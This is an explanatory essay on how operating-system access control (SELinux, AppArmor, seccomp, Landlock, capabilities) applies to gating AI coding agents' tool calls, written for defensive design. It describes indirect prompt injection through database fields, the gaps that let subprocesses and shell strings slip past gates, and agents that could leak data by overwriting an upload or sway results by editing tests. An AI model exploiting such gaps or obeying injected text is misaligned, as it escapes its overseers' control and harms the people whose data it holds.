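# What Operating System Access Control Teaches About Gating AI Agent Tool Calls

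## What happens when an AI agent asks to use a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools to read files, run commands, query databases and fetch web pages. The model chooses each step based on the last result. Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which resources. Operating systems have had it since the 1960s, when time-sharing machines first let many users share one computer. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) wrote that the original motive was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, and that the reasons are just as strong if "user" is replaced by "program". This reasoning applies well to a language model with a command line.

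A *tool call* is a model's request to run an operation outside itself. The *harness* is the program around the model that carries out tool calls and returns their results. Before the harness carries out a call, a *gate* checks it against a set of rules, called a *policy*, and returns allow, ask or deny.

### From the model's output to an effect

Suppose a company's nightly sales report starts showing wrong totals, and a developer gives the problem to a coding agent. The agent is allowed to read and edit one repository, run its tests and read the orders database. It is not allowed to change the database, read credentials or contact any host except the package registry, which supplies the project's software libraries. The agent queries the database through a tool, and the harness holds the password, so the agent never reads a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang,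 2026) calls this credential separation.

The harness first sends the model the developer's request and a description of every available tool. The model can only produce output, and when part of that output has the agreed structure, a tool's name with its arguments, the harness treats it as a tool call. In the usual loop, which *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents as pseudocode, the harness queries the model with the history so far, receives a rationale and a list of calls, executes each call, and appends its output to the history. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out, which can take hundreds of rounds.

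In that bare loop, the harness executes whatever the model requests without any check, normally with the privileges of the person who started the harness. A gate adds a check just before execution. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gate compares the call with deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Forbidding an action in the prompt therefore changes what the model attempts but not what the harness allows.

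How much information the gate has depends on the form of the call. The sales agent will probably start by reading the script that builds the report, using a *typed call*, which consists of a named function, `read_file`, and a path as its argument. The gate can see both the operation and the target, and the harness's own code opens the file. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tether* that existing monitors for agents assume calls of this kind. Even here the gate relies on the tool doing what it is described as doing, and Joos and Pradel count tools that do something else among the threats to an agent.

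Next the agent runs the tests. This is formally a typed call too, to a function named `shell`, but its only argument is a string such as `pytest tests/`. The shell parses the string and starts a Python program, which loads the test files and runs whatever code they contain. That code may write files, start other processes or open network connections, and none of this appears in the string.

Then the agent queries the database, perhaps with `SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY region`. This *SQL string* is a small program in another language, sent over a connection to the database server, which interprets it. Sistla and colleagues trace the requests that a command makes to the operating system. They report that they can detect and block database queries but cannot follow them in detail. The database system is the natural place for a finer check. In *Computer Security Technology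 Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) thought a secure query system was feasible even on the computers of the day, provided that it checked every reference to the data and that its users could not do general programming. The sales agent fails the second condition because it also has a shell.

### The guardrails in current coding agents

Coding agents now place up to three guardrails on tool calls: policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared these guardrails across six harnesses.

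A policy on built-in tools covers the operations that the harness implements, such as reading, editing and searching files. The harness can check the path in every call to these tools. But there are few of these operations, and the model uses the shell for everything else, where another program opens the file outside the policy. Anthropic has partly closed this gap in Claude Code. A rule that denies access to a path also applies to common file commands that the harness recognises in a shell string, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

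Shell command filters match the command's text against patterns. Among coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI matches prefixes, Claude Code uses wildcards, and Gemini CLI uses regular expressions. Claude Code also splits a compound command at the shell's operators and requires a matching rule for every part. Zhong and colleagues object to pattern matching in general because different commands can have the same effect, and what a program does can depend on its arguments and environment. Anthropic also calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments fragile.

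The operating system enforces a sandbox regardless of the command's text. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine can by default write only inside the current workspace and have no network access. A separate approval policy determines when the harness must stop and ask for permission. Sandboxes don't protect the files inside them, and they block legitimate commands that need something outside. Some harnesses therefore ask the user whether to rerun a failed command without the sandbox.

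| Harness | Built-in writes inside the project | Built-in access outside the project | Default shell filter rules | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask | ask | about 150 | opt-in |
| Codex CLI | allow | ask to read, deny writes | 120 | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | allow | ask | 10 | none |
| Gemini CLI | ask | deny | 75 | opt-in |
| Cursor | allow | allow | none | on, with fallback |
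| VS Code Copilot | ask | deny | 122 | opt-in |

The six agents show little agreement on sensible defaults. Only two turn the sandbox on by default, and both will offer to drop it. Rule counts are a weaker guide to strictness than they seem, since Cursor ships with no filter rules but sandboxes its commands, while OpenCode ships with ten rules and no sandbox. Codex CLI has 4,700 lines of code for its 120 rules and Copilot has 5,600 for its 122, or roughly 40 lines per rule, so much of the code presumably parses commands. Claude Code's rules are closed source, so outsiders cannot review them.

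The sandboxes use ordinary operating system mechanisms. Docker and Bubblewrap build a restricted view of the file system before the command starts. Landlock, a Linux facility, lets a running process add restrictions to itself but never remove them. These details change quickly. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock for Codex CLI, but OpenAI's documentation now lists Bubblewrap plus seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel.

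### The access matrix and the reference monitor

The vocabulary for analysing all this is about fifty years old. Anderson used *subject* for a user or program that gains access to something and *object* for the thing it reaches, which may be data, a device or another program. A *permission*, in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Lampson arranged these in an *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (he wrote "domain"), a column for each object and the permissions in the cells. For the sales report it looks like this:

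| | Repository | Tests | Orders database | Credentials | Package registry | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write | run | read, write | read | connect | connect |
| Agent | read, write | run | read | none | connect | none |

These two rows show most of the difficulty in gating agents. The harness runs under the developer's account, so the operating system applies the developer's row to everything the agent starts, and something else has to enforce the agent's row.

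Real systems do not store the whole matrix, because most cells are empty. A system can instead store each column with its object, as an access control list, or each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it.

Systems also differ in who may edit the cells. Under *discretionary* control, the creator of an object can change who has access to it. Under *mandatory* control, a central authority sets the rules, and the users and programs subject to them cannot change them. Claude Code has some of each, according to guidance that the University of Vermont updated in August 2026. Users cannot undo a deny rule that administrators set centrally, even though the harness that enforces it is an ordinary process. The kernel enforces the sandbox's rules on reading files, but users can loosen them. So a product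 can have strong enforcement without central control, or central control without strong enforcement.

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them was malicious, not merely careless, and could write and run programs. The panel proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of authorised types of reference. An implementation must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have met the requirements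 either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

Agent gates have trouble with the same requirements. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares, so it is not invoked for what a subprocess does later. Tampering is a risk where the agent can write to the directory that holds its own settings; Codex keeps its configuration directory read-only inside the otherwise writable workspace. Strict analysis becomes impossible once a language model makes the decision, and Codex can already route approval requests to a reviewer model instead of the user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a monitor correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still look for the 1 per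 cent it allows.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also set out eight design principles, and three of them matter most for a gate. *Least privilege* means that a program holds only the authority its task needs. For an agent, that authority isn't known until the user states the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one issue in a project tracker. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and the authority it needs changes with the user's next request.

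*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. Reusing the result of an earlier check calls for caution, because authority may have changed since then. Claude Code reuses a result this way when a user approves a shell command with "don't ask again". The harness stores that approval permanently for that project and command.

*Default deny*, which the paper calls fail-safe defaults, means that access requires a rule granting it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a rule fails to grant access it should, somebody cannot do their work and complains, but if a rule fails to block access it should, work continues as normal and the error can stay hidden for years. A list of forbidden commands carries this second risk because it relies on rules that block access.

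### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads while working and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This threat has no close counterpart in the older literature. Joos and Pradel distinguish direct injection, through parts of the task description that an attacker controls, from indirect injection, through the output of a tool. The sales agent's ordinary work exposes it to indirect injection. If the orders table has a field for customers' notes, strangers can write text there that reaches the model through a query the policy allows.

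Agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find during a task, so a flat ban would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and that an agent asked to summarise one issue may rightly read a second that the first depends on. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents track the source poorly. The closest parallel the researchers find is a program that loads new code while running, which browsers handle by confining the new code.

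A gate similarly limits what a manipulated model can do, without preventing the manipulation itself. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, aims to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent deliberately proposes them. A gate also helps guard against honest mistakes, which far outnumber injections in the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Expressiveness, misconfiguration and the semantic gap

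Whether a gate can hold the sales agent to its row of the matrix depends on three things.

*Expressiveness* is the range of restrictions that can be written in a policy language, the notation for the rules. Some limits on an agent are easy to write, such as Codex's rules that list permitted hosts, which also apply to the subprocesses that a command starts. "Read the orders database but do not change it" is harder, because file paths and host names don't distinguish a query that reads from one that writes. Limits that depend on history are harder still. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then issues the same upload command again. The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second, but a rule based only on the command cannot do both.

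*Misconfiguration* is a policy that permits or forbids something its author did not intend. In Claude Code's file rules, for example, a path with one leading slash starts from the project's root, and only a path with two starts from the root of the file system. A developer who writes a deny rule for a credentials file as an ordinary Unix absolute path therefore protects a location that probably does not exist, and gets no error message. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper predicted that people who must translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language will make errors. Leaving out a rule is just as easy, and *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

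The *semantic gap* is the difference between the information a gate has about a request and what the request will do. Christodorescu and colleagues find an extreme form of it in browser agents, whose tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, so a rule about clicks is useless for stopping a purchase. For the sales agent, the gap is widest when it runs the tests, because a short, familiar command executes all the code in the test files, including code the agent wrote a minute earlier. The developer can hardly refuse the command, because the agent needs the tests to find out whether its repair works.

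## What SELinux rules and sandbox profiles can say

An operating system can let the sales agent's tests run and still limit their effects, because the kernel checks each file they open and each connection they make, regardless of how the command was written. How finely it can limit them depends on the policy language. SELinux, a mandatory access control system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2001, has the most elaborate policy language on Linux. AppArmor does a similar job with rules about file paths, and programs can use seccomp and Landlock to restrict themselves. Manuals and design documents establish what a rule in each language can express. Several also contain warnings about mistakes people make, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone writes the rules correctly.

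### Type enforcement

SELinux attaches a *security context* of the form `user:role:type` to every process and every object. Joe's shell might have the context `joe:user_r:user_t`. Access depends almost entirely on the type, according to Pearson's *Concepts* (2006), a chapter of the textbook *SELinux by Example*. A process's role limits which types it can take on, but a file's user and role have no effect on access. SELinux writers usually call a process's type its *domain*.

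Access comes from allow rules, which have four parts: a source type, a target type, an object class and a set of permissions. The chapter gives this example:

```
allow user_t bin_t : file { read execute getattr };
```

An SELinux rule can let a process in the domain `user_t` read, execute and look up the attributes of any ordinary file of type `bin_t`. The rule gives no access to a directory with the same label, because directories belong to a different class. SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, even to root. Ordinary Unix permissions still apply, so both systems must allow an access. Unix has read, write and execute permissions, while *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) reports 91 classes and 1,603 permissions in Android's version of SELinux as of July 2017.

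This is Lampson's access matrix with the rows and columns grouped, so that one rule can cover thousands of files. An *attribute* groups them further by naming a set of types, and a rule about the attribute applies to every type in the set. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* gives the example of one rule that lets every user domain execute files of type `bin_t`.

SELinux rules only help if each program runs in the right domain. The textbook chapter explains this with the program that changes passwords. On ordinary Linux it runs as root, so a bug in it exposes the whole machine. Under SELinux it runs in its own domain, `passwd_t`, which may modify the password file and little else. But a user starts it from a shell, and a new process inherits the shell's domain, `user_t`. The process must therefore switch to `passwd_t` when it executes the password program, and this *domain transition*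 requires three permissions. `user_t` must be allowed to execute the program's file. `passwd_t` must have `entrypoint` permission on that file's type, which limits which programs can be used to enter the domain. `user_t` must also be allowed to transition to `passwd_t`. A separate `type_transition` rule makes the switch happen by default, but it doesn't grant any of these permissions.

A domain transition could also give the sales agent's commands a row of their own in the matrix, separate from the developer's. The harness would start shell commands through a small launcher program that moves them into a new domain:

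```
type agent_t, domain;
type agent_exec_t, exec_type, file_type;
type sales_repo_t, file_type;
type sales_secret_t, file_type;

# how a command gets into the agent's domain
role user_r types agent_t;
allow user_t agent_exec_t : file { getattr execute };
allow agent_t agent_exec_t : file entrypoint;
allow user_t agent_t : process transition;
type_transition user_t agent_exec_t : process agent_t;

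# what it may do there
allow agent_t bin_t : file { getattr open read execute execute_no_trans };
allow agent_t sales_repo_t : dir { search open read write add_name remove_name };
allow agent_t sales_repo_t : file { getattr open read write create unlink };
allow agent_t http_port_t : tcp_socket name_connect;

neverallow agent_t sales_secret_t : file { open read write };
```

The permission `execute_no_trans` lets a process run a program without leaving its domain, so the shell, Python and the test code all stay in `agent_t`. A working policy would need many more rules, such as those for shared libraries and temporary files. The network rule is looser than the developer wants because it permits connections to web ports on any host. SELinux can use the Linux firewall to label traffic by address, but its rules cannot refer to host names.

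### Assertions and exclusions

The `neverallow` line in the fragment is an assertion that the policy compiler checks, and it has no effect at run time. Smalley and Fraser explain in a comment in the policy source that the compiler rejects a policy if any allow rule grants what the assertion forbids. `agent_t` carries the attribute `domain`, so a rule that lets every domain read every file would also let the agent read the credentials. If a colleague later added such a rule, the compiler would reject it. Im and colleagues take `neverallow` as a sign of how complex policies have become. SELinux denies everything by default, so an assertion is useful only to policy authors who worry that they have allowed too much by accident.

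The assertion also has to be checked at the right moment, and some systems don't check it by default. Nall (2019), in *neverallow rules*, reported that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.6 accepted a module whose assertions the existing policy already violated. The administrator had to turn checking on, which raised the time to install a trivial module from about 0.3 seconds to about 14 seconds. Android is stricter and, according to Smalley, checks the assertions when the manufacturer builds the policy and again when the device goes through certification.

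For a long time, an administrator who wanted to remove a permission granted by the distribution's SELinux policy had to rewrite that policy and merge in every later update. Red Hat's *How SELinux deny rules improve system security* (2025) describes a remedy, a `deny` rule that removes matching permissions before the compiler checks the assertions. One of its examples stops restricted users from running `ssh`. Another stops a system administrator from reading home directories, but that administrator can lift the restriction by switching SELinux out of enforcing mode.

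Rules that allow every domain except a named group can grant more access than intended. The Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* discusses a rule that opens a debugging device to every domain except the one for third-party apps. Those apps can also run services in another domain, which the rule does not exclude, and any domain that Android adds later gets access automatically. The guide recommends listing the few domains that need the device instead.

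### Permissive mode and learned rules

SELinux runs in either *enforcing* mode, which blocks and logs whatever the policy does not allow, or *permissive* mode, which only logs it. An administrator can also make a single domain permissive while the rest of the system stays in enforcing mode.

Permissive mode is useful for writing a policy because one denial can hide others. To read a file, a program searches the directory, opens the file and then reads it. If the policy denies the first step in enforcing mode, the program fails there and the log never shows the other two. Android's guide describes two weeks as a reasonable time to leave a new device in permissive mode and advises manufacturers to start enforcing as early as they can.

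The log can then supply the rules. A tool called `audit2allow` reads the denials and prints allow rules that would have prevented them. In the example in its manual page, by Srivastava and Walsh (2010), *audit2allow*, an application has tried to read a configuration file, and the tool produces this:

```
allow myapp_t etc_t : file { getattr open read };
```

The rule covers every file of type `etc_t`, the general label for system configuration, though the application may have needed only one. The manual warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* suggests using the tool only after changes to labels and to the policy's built-in switches have failed.

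Android's guide gives an example where `audit2allow` suggests the wrong fix. The media server tries to open the graphics processor's device file, which has no label of its own and so carries the device directory's default label. The rule `audit2allow` suggests would give the media server access to every file with that default label. The correct fix is to give the graphics processor its own label, `gpu_device`. This needs no new rule because Android's core policy already lets the media server use files with that label. `audit2allow` cannot suggest this fix because it can only add permissions between existing labels.

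Im and colleagues say Android developers commonly turn denials into rules. The guide reports on two devices where the manufacturer's additions made up 50 and 40 per cent of the policy, when the recommended share is 5 to 10 per cent. Rewriting those additions made the policies much smaller with no loss of function, and many of the discarded permissions had probably come from `audit2allow`.

A log of behaviour can also be too narrow. For *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers an hour to confine a 115-line program with seccomp. One of them traced the program and copied the system calls into the filter. The filter was too permissive because it allowed all the calls the program makes only while starting up. It also left out the call the program needs to exit after an error, because no error had occurred during the trace.

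Both problems would be worse for an agent. A password program does roughly the same thing every day, whereas the sales agent's next task may require files that it has never used before. If someone plants instructions in the orders table during the learning period, the agent's response to them will be logged as normal behaviour. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code is a small version of the same procedure, since a developer can use it to turn each annoying refusal into a permanent rule.

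### Paths or labels

AppArmor doesn't use types. A profile applies to a program and lists paths as shell-style patterns, so the repository rule for the sales agent would be one line, `/srv/sales-report/** rw,`. In April 2007, AppArmor's developers were trying to get it into the Linux kernel over the objections of SELinux's developers, and both groups explained their positions on the kernel mailing list.

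In *AppArmor FAQ*, Johansen (2007) argued that programs depend on names. The login program opens `/etc/passwd` and expects a valid list of accounts, so it makes sense to protect whatever file has that name. People also already refer to files by path, and a path pattern can cover files that do not exist yet. Johansen accepted that labels are a good way to keep data secret, because the label stays with the data, but associated that need with intelligence agencies.

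In *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, Morris (2007) objected that a path is a means of finding an object and "tells you nothing reliable" about its security. Links and separate views of the file system can give one file several names, or put an unexpected file behind a familiar name. He added that Unix permission bits are labels, since the file system stores them with the file and not with its path. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, explained that AppArmor could therefore apply two different policies to the same file, depending on the name a program used. But LWN also noted that the biggest objection disappears if the system controls who may create new links, and that Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, did not think the use of paths should keep AppArmor out of the kernel.

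Smalley (2007), of the NSA, complained instead that AppArmor gives "no system view", only separate profiles. If a developer wants to guarantee that only the harness can read the database password, one SELinux `neverallow` rule can assert that for every domain on the machine. With AppArmor, somebody would have to read every profile and then consider the programs that have none. Smalley was answering David Lang, who had pointed out that a list of permitted files still keeps a compromised web server away from everything else. That protection seems sufficient for gating one agent on one laptop, but Smalley's objection matters more on a server where many agents share data.

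Crispin Cowan of AppArmor said that AppArmor gave up control over information flow to be easy to use. MacMillan (2007) called this a false choice. MacMillan also argued that the hard part of using either SELinux or AppArmor is working out what access to allow, and that the notation matters little by comparison, so one should choose the more complete system.

David Wagner (2007) disagreed. A computer scientist at Berkeley, he had helped build Janus, an early sandbox that Johansen counted among AppArmor's predecessors. He found SELinux policies "more or less inscrutable" and said he often disabled a policy, or all of SELinux, because he could not tell what it was doing. He thought he could learn to edit an AppArmor profile after five minutes with the manual. He argued that a tool people understand might give more security overall, even if it covers less, because they are more likely to use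 it correctly, or at all. He called the comparison speculative and wanted both systems in the kernel.

Morris replied that people also switch AppArmor off when it breaks their applications. He also cited a mail client profile, generated by AppArmor's learning mode, that let the program change user identity. When someone asked why a mail client needed that right, AppArmor's chief architect could only answer that the program had used it. Morris concluded that the complexity lies in the underlying system, whatever the notation. He compared SELinux policy to assembly language, which users were never meant to write, and expected friendlier languages to be built on top of it.

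As Wagner proposed, both systems are in the kernel. AppArmor is the default on Ubuntu and Debian, and SELinux is the default on Fedora and Red Hat. SELinux still covers more, according to the AppArmor project's own comparison, with checks at 217 of the kernel's security hooks in Linux 6.19, compared with AppArmor's 80. But Red Hat Enterprise Linux leaves all human users, including administrators, unconfined by default, so a coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal would also be unconfined unless someone had written a domain transition like the one above. Wagner's evidence was one expert's experience, but this default suggests that Red Hat also doubts that ordinary users will put up with the full system.

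### Sandboxes that programs apply to themselves

SELinux and AppArmor need an administrator to set them up. A harness is an ordinary program, so it needs a mechanism it can apply to its own child processes without special rights.

A process uses *seccomp* by installing a small filter program, which the kernel runs on every later system call (a request from the process to the kernel). The filter receives the call's number and argument values, and can permit the call, log it, return an error or kill the process. It can also refer the decision to a supervising program, which is close to a gate's "ask". Child processes inherit the filter.

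Seccomp's main limit comes from how programs pass arguments to system calls. A small number, such as the flag for opening a file for writing, is passed as a value that the filter can test. A path or network address stays in the program's memory, and the filter receives only a pointer, which it cannot follow. Seccomp can therefore forbid all writing or all internet connections, but it cannot distinguish the repository from the credentials. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could change the memory after the check. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering is not a sandbox and recommends combining it with other mechanisms.

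Seccomp is also hard to use well. The six working filters in Alhindi and Hallett's trial permitted between 9 and 27 system calls for the same short program, though every developer tried to allow only the calls the program needed. The researchers acknowledge that their sample of seven people was tiny, but all of them had used seccomp before.

OpenBSD's *pledge* gives up detail for simplicity. A program promises to use only certain broad groups of operations from then on, such as reading files or using the network, and the kernel kills it if it does anything else. The companion call *unveil* lists the paths that stay visible, each with read, write, execute or create rights. The two calls can express much of the sales agent's row in a few lines. But OpenBSD's developers built pledge for programmers who restrict their own code, and a harness does much of its work by starting other programs. Those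 programs start without restrictions unless the process that launches them has set promises for them in advance.

Landlock can restrict file access by directory, which seccomp cannot. As *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains, a process builds a ruleset that names directories and the actions permitted beneath them, then applies it to itself. Newer kernels add rules for TCP and UDP ports and for some administrative privileges. All child processes inherit the restrictions. If a process adds more rulesets, an action is allowed only if every ruleset permits it.

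Landlock also offers a way around the 2007 dispute. The developer specifies a path, but the program opens that directory and attaches the rule to the directory itself. The kernel therefore enforces the rule even if a bind mount gives the directory a second path.

Programs set up Landlock through calls in C or a similar language. In shorthand, a profile for the sales agent's shell commands could look like this:

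```
deny unless listed:   all file actions, all TCP and UDP
/usr                  read, execute
/srv/sales-report     read, execute, write, create, delete
port 53               TCP connect, UDP send    (name lookup)
port 443              TCP connect              (package registry)
```

It is much shorter than the SELinux fragment and needs no labels, though in practice it would also have to allow access to a temporary directory and some system files. The credentials are out of reach because no rule covers them, but this protection fails if the developer keeps them inside the repository, as many projects do. Within a ruleset, one matching rule anywhere along a path permits access, so an author cannot permit a directory and then exclude one file in it. The developer would have to move the credentials or list the permitted subdirectories one by one.

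The network rules name ports, so allowing port 443 for the package registry also allows connections to every other secure website. Salaün recommends that programs drop any restrictions the running kernel does not support, so that they keep working. With that approach, this profile would leave the network open on a kernel from before Landlock's fourth version.

Bubblewrap relies on *namespaces*, which give a process its own view of the system. It can make the whole file system read-only except for the project, and leave out other directories so the agent's commands have no path to them. The view either includes the network or omits it. To permit a single host, a harness can remove the network and run a proxy outside the sandbox that can check the host name in each request. On macOS, coding agents use Apple's *Seatbelt*. Its profiles typically start by denying everything and then permit operations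 such as writing files under a given path. Seatbelt resembles AppArmor in its use of path patterns, but the harness can generate a new profile for each command.

### Restrictions that no rule can express

| Restriction on the sales agent | SELinux | Seccomp | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only in the repository | yes, after labelling | no | yes |
| Never read the credentials | yes | no | yes, if they lie outside permitted directories |
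| Connect only to the package registry | by port or address | no | by port |
| Read the orders table but change nothing | only with a label-aware database | no | no |
| Only for this task | no | only if the harness builds a filter per task | only if the harness builds a ruleset per task |
| Only after the tests pass | no | no | no |

The kernel can't enforce a rule specific to the orders table because it controls access to files and connections, and every query uses the same connection to the database server. SELinux's policy language could express such a rule, since it isn't limited to kernel objects. *The SELinux Notebook* describes *object managers*, which can be ordinary programs outside the kernel that label their own objects and request access decisions from SELinux. Developers have built one for the PostgreSQL database, where a rule can allow a domain to select from a table but not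 update it. Restricting access to the orders table therefore requires a check inside the database more than a new policy language.

"Only for this task" fails for another reason. SELinux rules refer to types, and a task is not a type. An administrator could create a domain for every task, but the policy is managed centrally and changes slowly. Im and colleagues point out that Android loads the policy when the device starts, so the policy cannot reflect permissions that users grant later. Landlock and Seatbelt do better because the harness can write a new profile for each command. But a person or program must first work out which directories the task requires, and the profile language does not help with that.

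Type enforcement can partly enforce "only after the tests pass" by making data pass through domains in a fixed order. The agent writes code of one type. A trusted test runner is the only program that may read that type and write a second type, for approved code. The release program may read only approved code. The rules then guarantee that nothing reaches release without going through the runner. But they don't cover how the runner determines whether the tests passed, and an agent that may edit the tests can influence the result.

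Labels only partly help with the repeated upload that Sistla and colleagues describe, where a confidential inventory has replaced the harmless report. When a program copies data into an existing file, the file keeps its old label, so SELinux would treat the second upload the same as the first. The policy could prevent the leak only by never letting the agent read the inventory, even for a task that needs it.

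Rules can be more expressive if the policy is a program. Linux can now run small programs in the kernel, in a format called BPF, at the points where SELinux makes its checks. Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Linux Mandatory Access Control Policy Enforcement Mechanisms*, found that this allows any security logic that can be written as code. They wanted to stop certain users from executing programs that run with the program owner's privileges. They could state this rule directly in BPF, but the nearest SELinux equivalent covered only particular commands. A BPF program can also store information about earlier events, which a rule about types cannot. They report that BPF is more work to administer. It is also harder to analyse, because an auditor can search a complete SELinux policy for every route from `agent_t` to the credentials, but there is no such general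 search for arbitrary code.

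## What capabilities can say, and the confused deputy

Under SELinux, AppArmor or Landlock, a program can request any file by name, and the kernel decides whether to open it. In a capability system, a program holds references to the objects it may use and has no other way to reach anything. The policy is the set of references the program has been given.

Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that many people could use at once. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 history of capability computers, explains the design. Each process has a *C-list*, a numbered list of capabilities. Each capability identifies one object and the actions the process may perform on it, such as reading or executing a block of memory. The process refers to an object by its capability's position in the list, so it cannot refer to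 an object if the list has no capability for it.

A process can also start another process with an empty C-list, copy capabilities from its own list into the new list, and remove them later. This is useful for debugging because a faulty program can damage only the objects its author gave it. A harness could similarly start the sales agent's tests with a list that contains only a capability for the repository. People still need names for long-lived objects, so the design has directories that pair text names with capabilities. A process can look up a name only in a directory it holds a capability for.

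### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story that Norm Hardy calls nearly true. In the 1970s, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Hardy had already heard of capabilities and thought them neat, but this incident convinced him that they were necessary.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Engineers had added code to the compiler to record which language features people used, and it stored these statistics in a file in the same directory. To let the compiler write that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in SYSX, including the billing records. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory,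 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code for debugging output, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could reject the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code for debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its licence.

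The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program asking to open the file. But the compiler meant to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's authority, and a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority applied. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*, meaning one that can be tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. A tighter licence would not have solved this. If the compiler could write only the statistics file, the bills would be safe, but a user could still destroy the statistics by naming that file for the debugging output.

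Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could open the debugging file explicitly as the user. But some applications needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user supplies a reference to the output file with the request. The user cannot supply a reference to the billing file without having one. The compiler writes statistics through the first reference and output through the second, and never handles a file name.

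*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying problem *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone deemed worthy. In Unix, for example, a program opens a file without presenting a credential, and the kernel checks who is running the program. Capabilities and access control lists can record the same access matrix, but in a list-based system a program receives the name of an object separately from the right to use it. In Hardy's story, the user supplied the name, while the engineers had granted the right.

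### Narrowing a reference and passing it on

Unix already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that process. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) turned descriptors into proper capabilities for FreeBSD, a Unix system.

A program permanently gives up its ambient authority by calling `cap_enter`. After that, neither it nor any process it starts can open a file by its full path, name a network address or refer to other processes by process ID. The program can still use the descriptors it holds, including those for directories, so a program with a descriptor for `/lib` can open the libraries in that directory but not the password file, which is stored elsewhere.

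A second call, `cap_new`, wraps a descriptor in a mask of about 60 possible rights. An ordinary read-only descriptor still lets a program change the file's permission bits, but the mask can remove that right. If the program wraps a capability again, the new rights must be a subset of the old ones. This narrowing is called *attenuation*. The program can then pass the narrower capability to a child process or send it over a local socket.

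Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a network monitoring tool with a long history of security holes. They added two lines to put it into capability mode after it had opened its network source. They then noticed that it could still read the user's keystrokes, so they restricted its keyboard input descriptor too. Host name lookup also stopped working, because the system library didn't open its configuration file until it first needed it, and by then capability mode blocked access. Sandboxing the compression tool gzip took 409 more lines, a 16 per cent increase in its code, and the researchers at first forgot to pass the compression level into the sandbox. They recommend tracing real use to find out what a program needs, much as administrators do with `audit2allow`.

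Descriptors work only while one kernel controls both sides. Between separate machines, a capability has to be a message. *Macaroons* are tokens for this purpose, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the orders database issued the sales agent's harness with a macaroon. The database has a secret key *K* and picks a random value, the nonce:

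```
s0 = HMAC(K,  nonce)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "table = orders")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = select")
```

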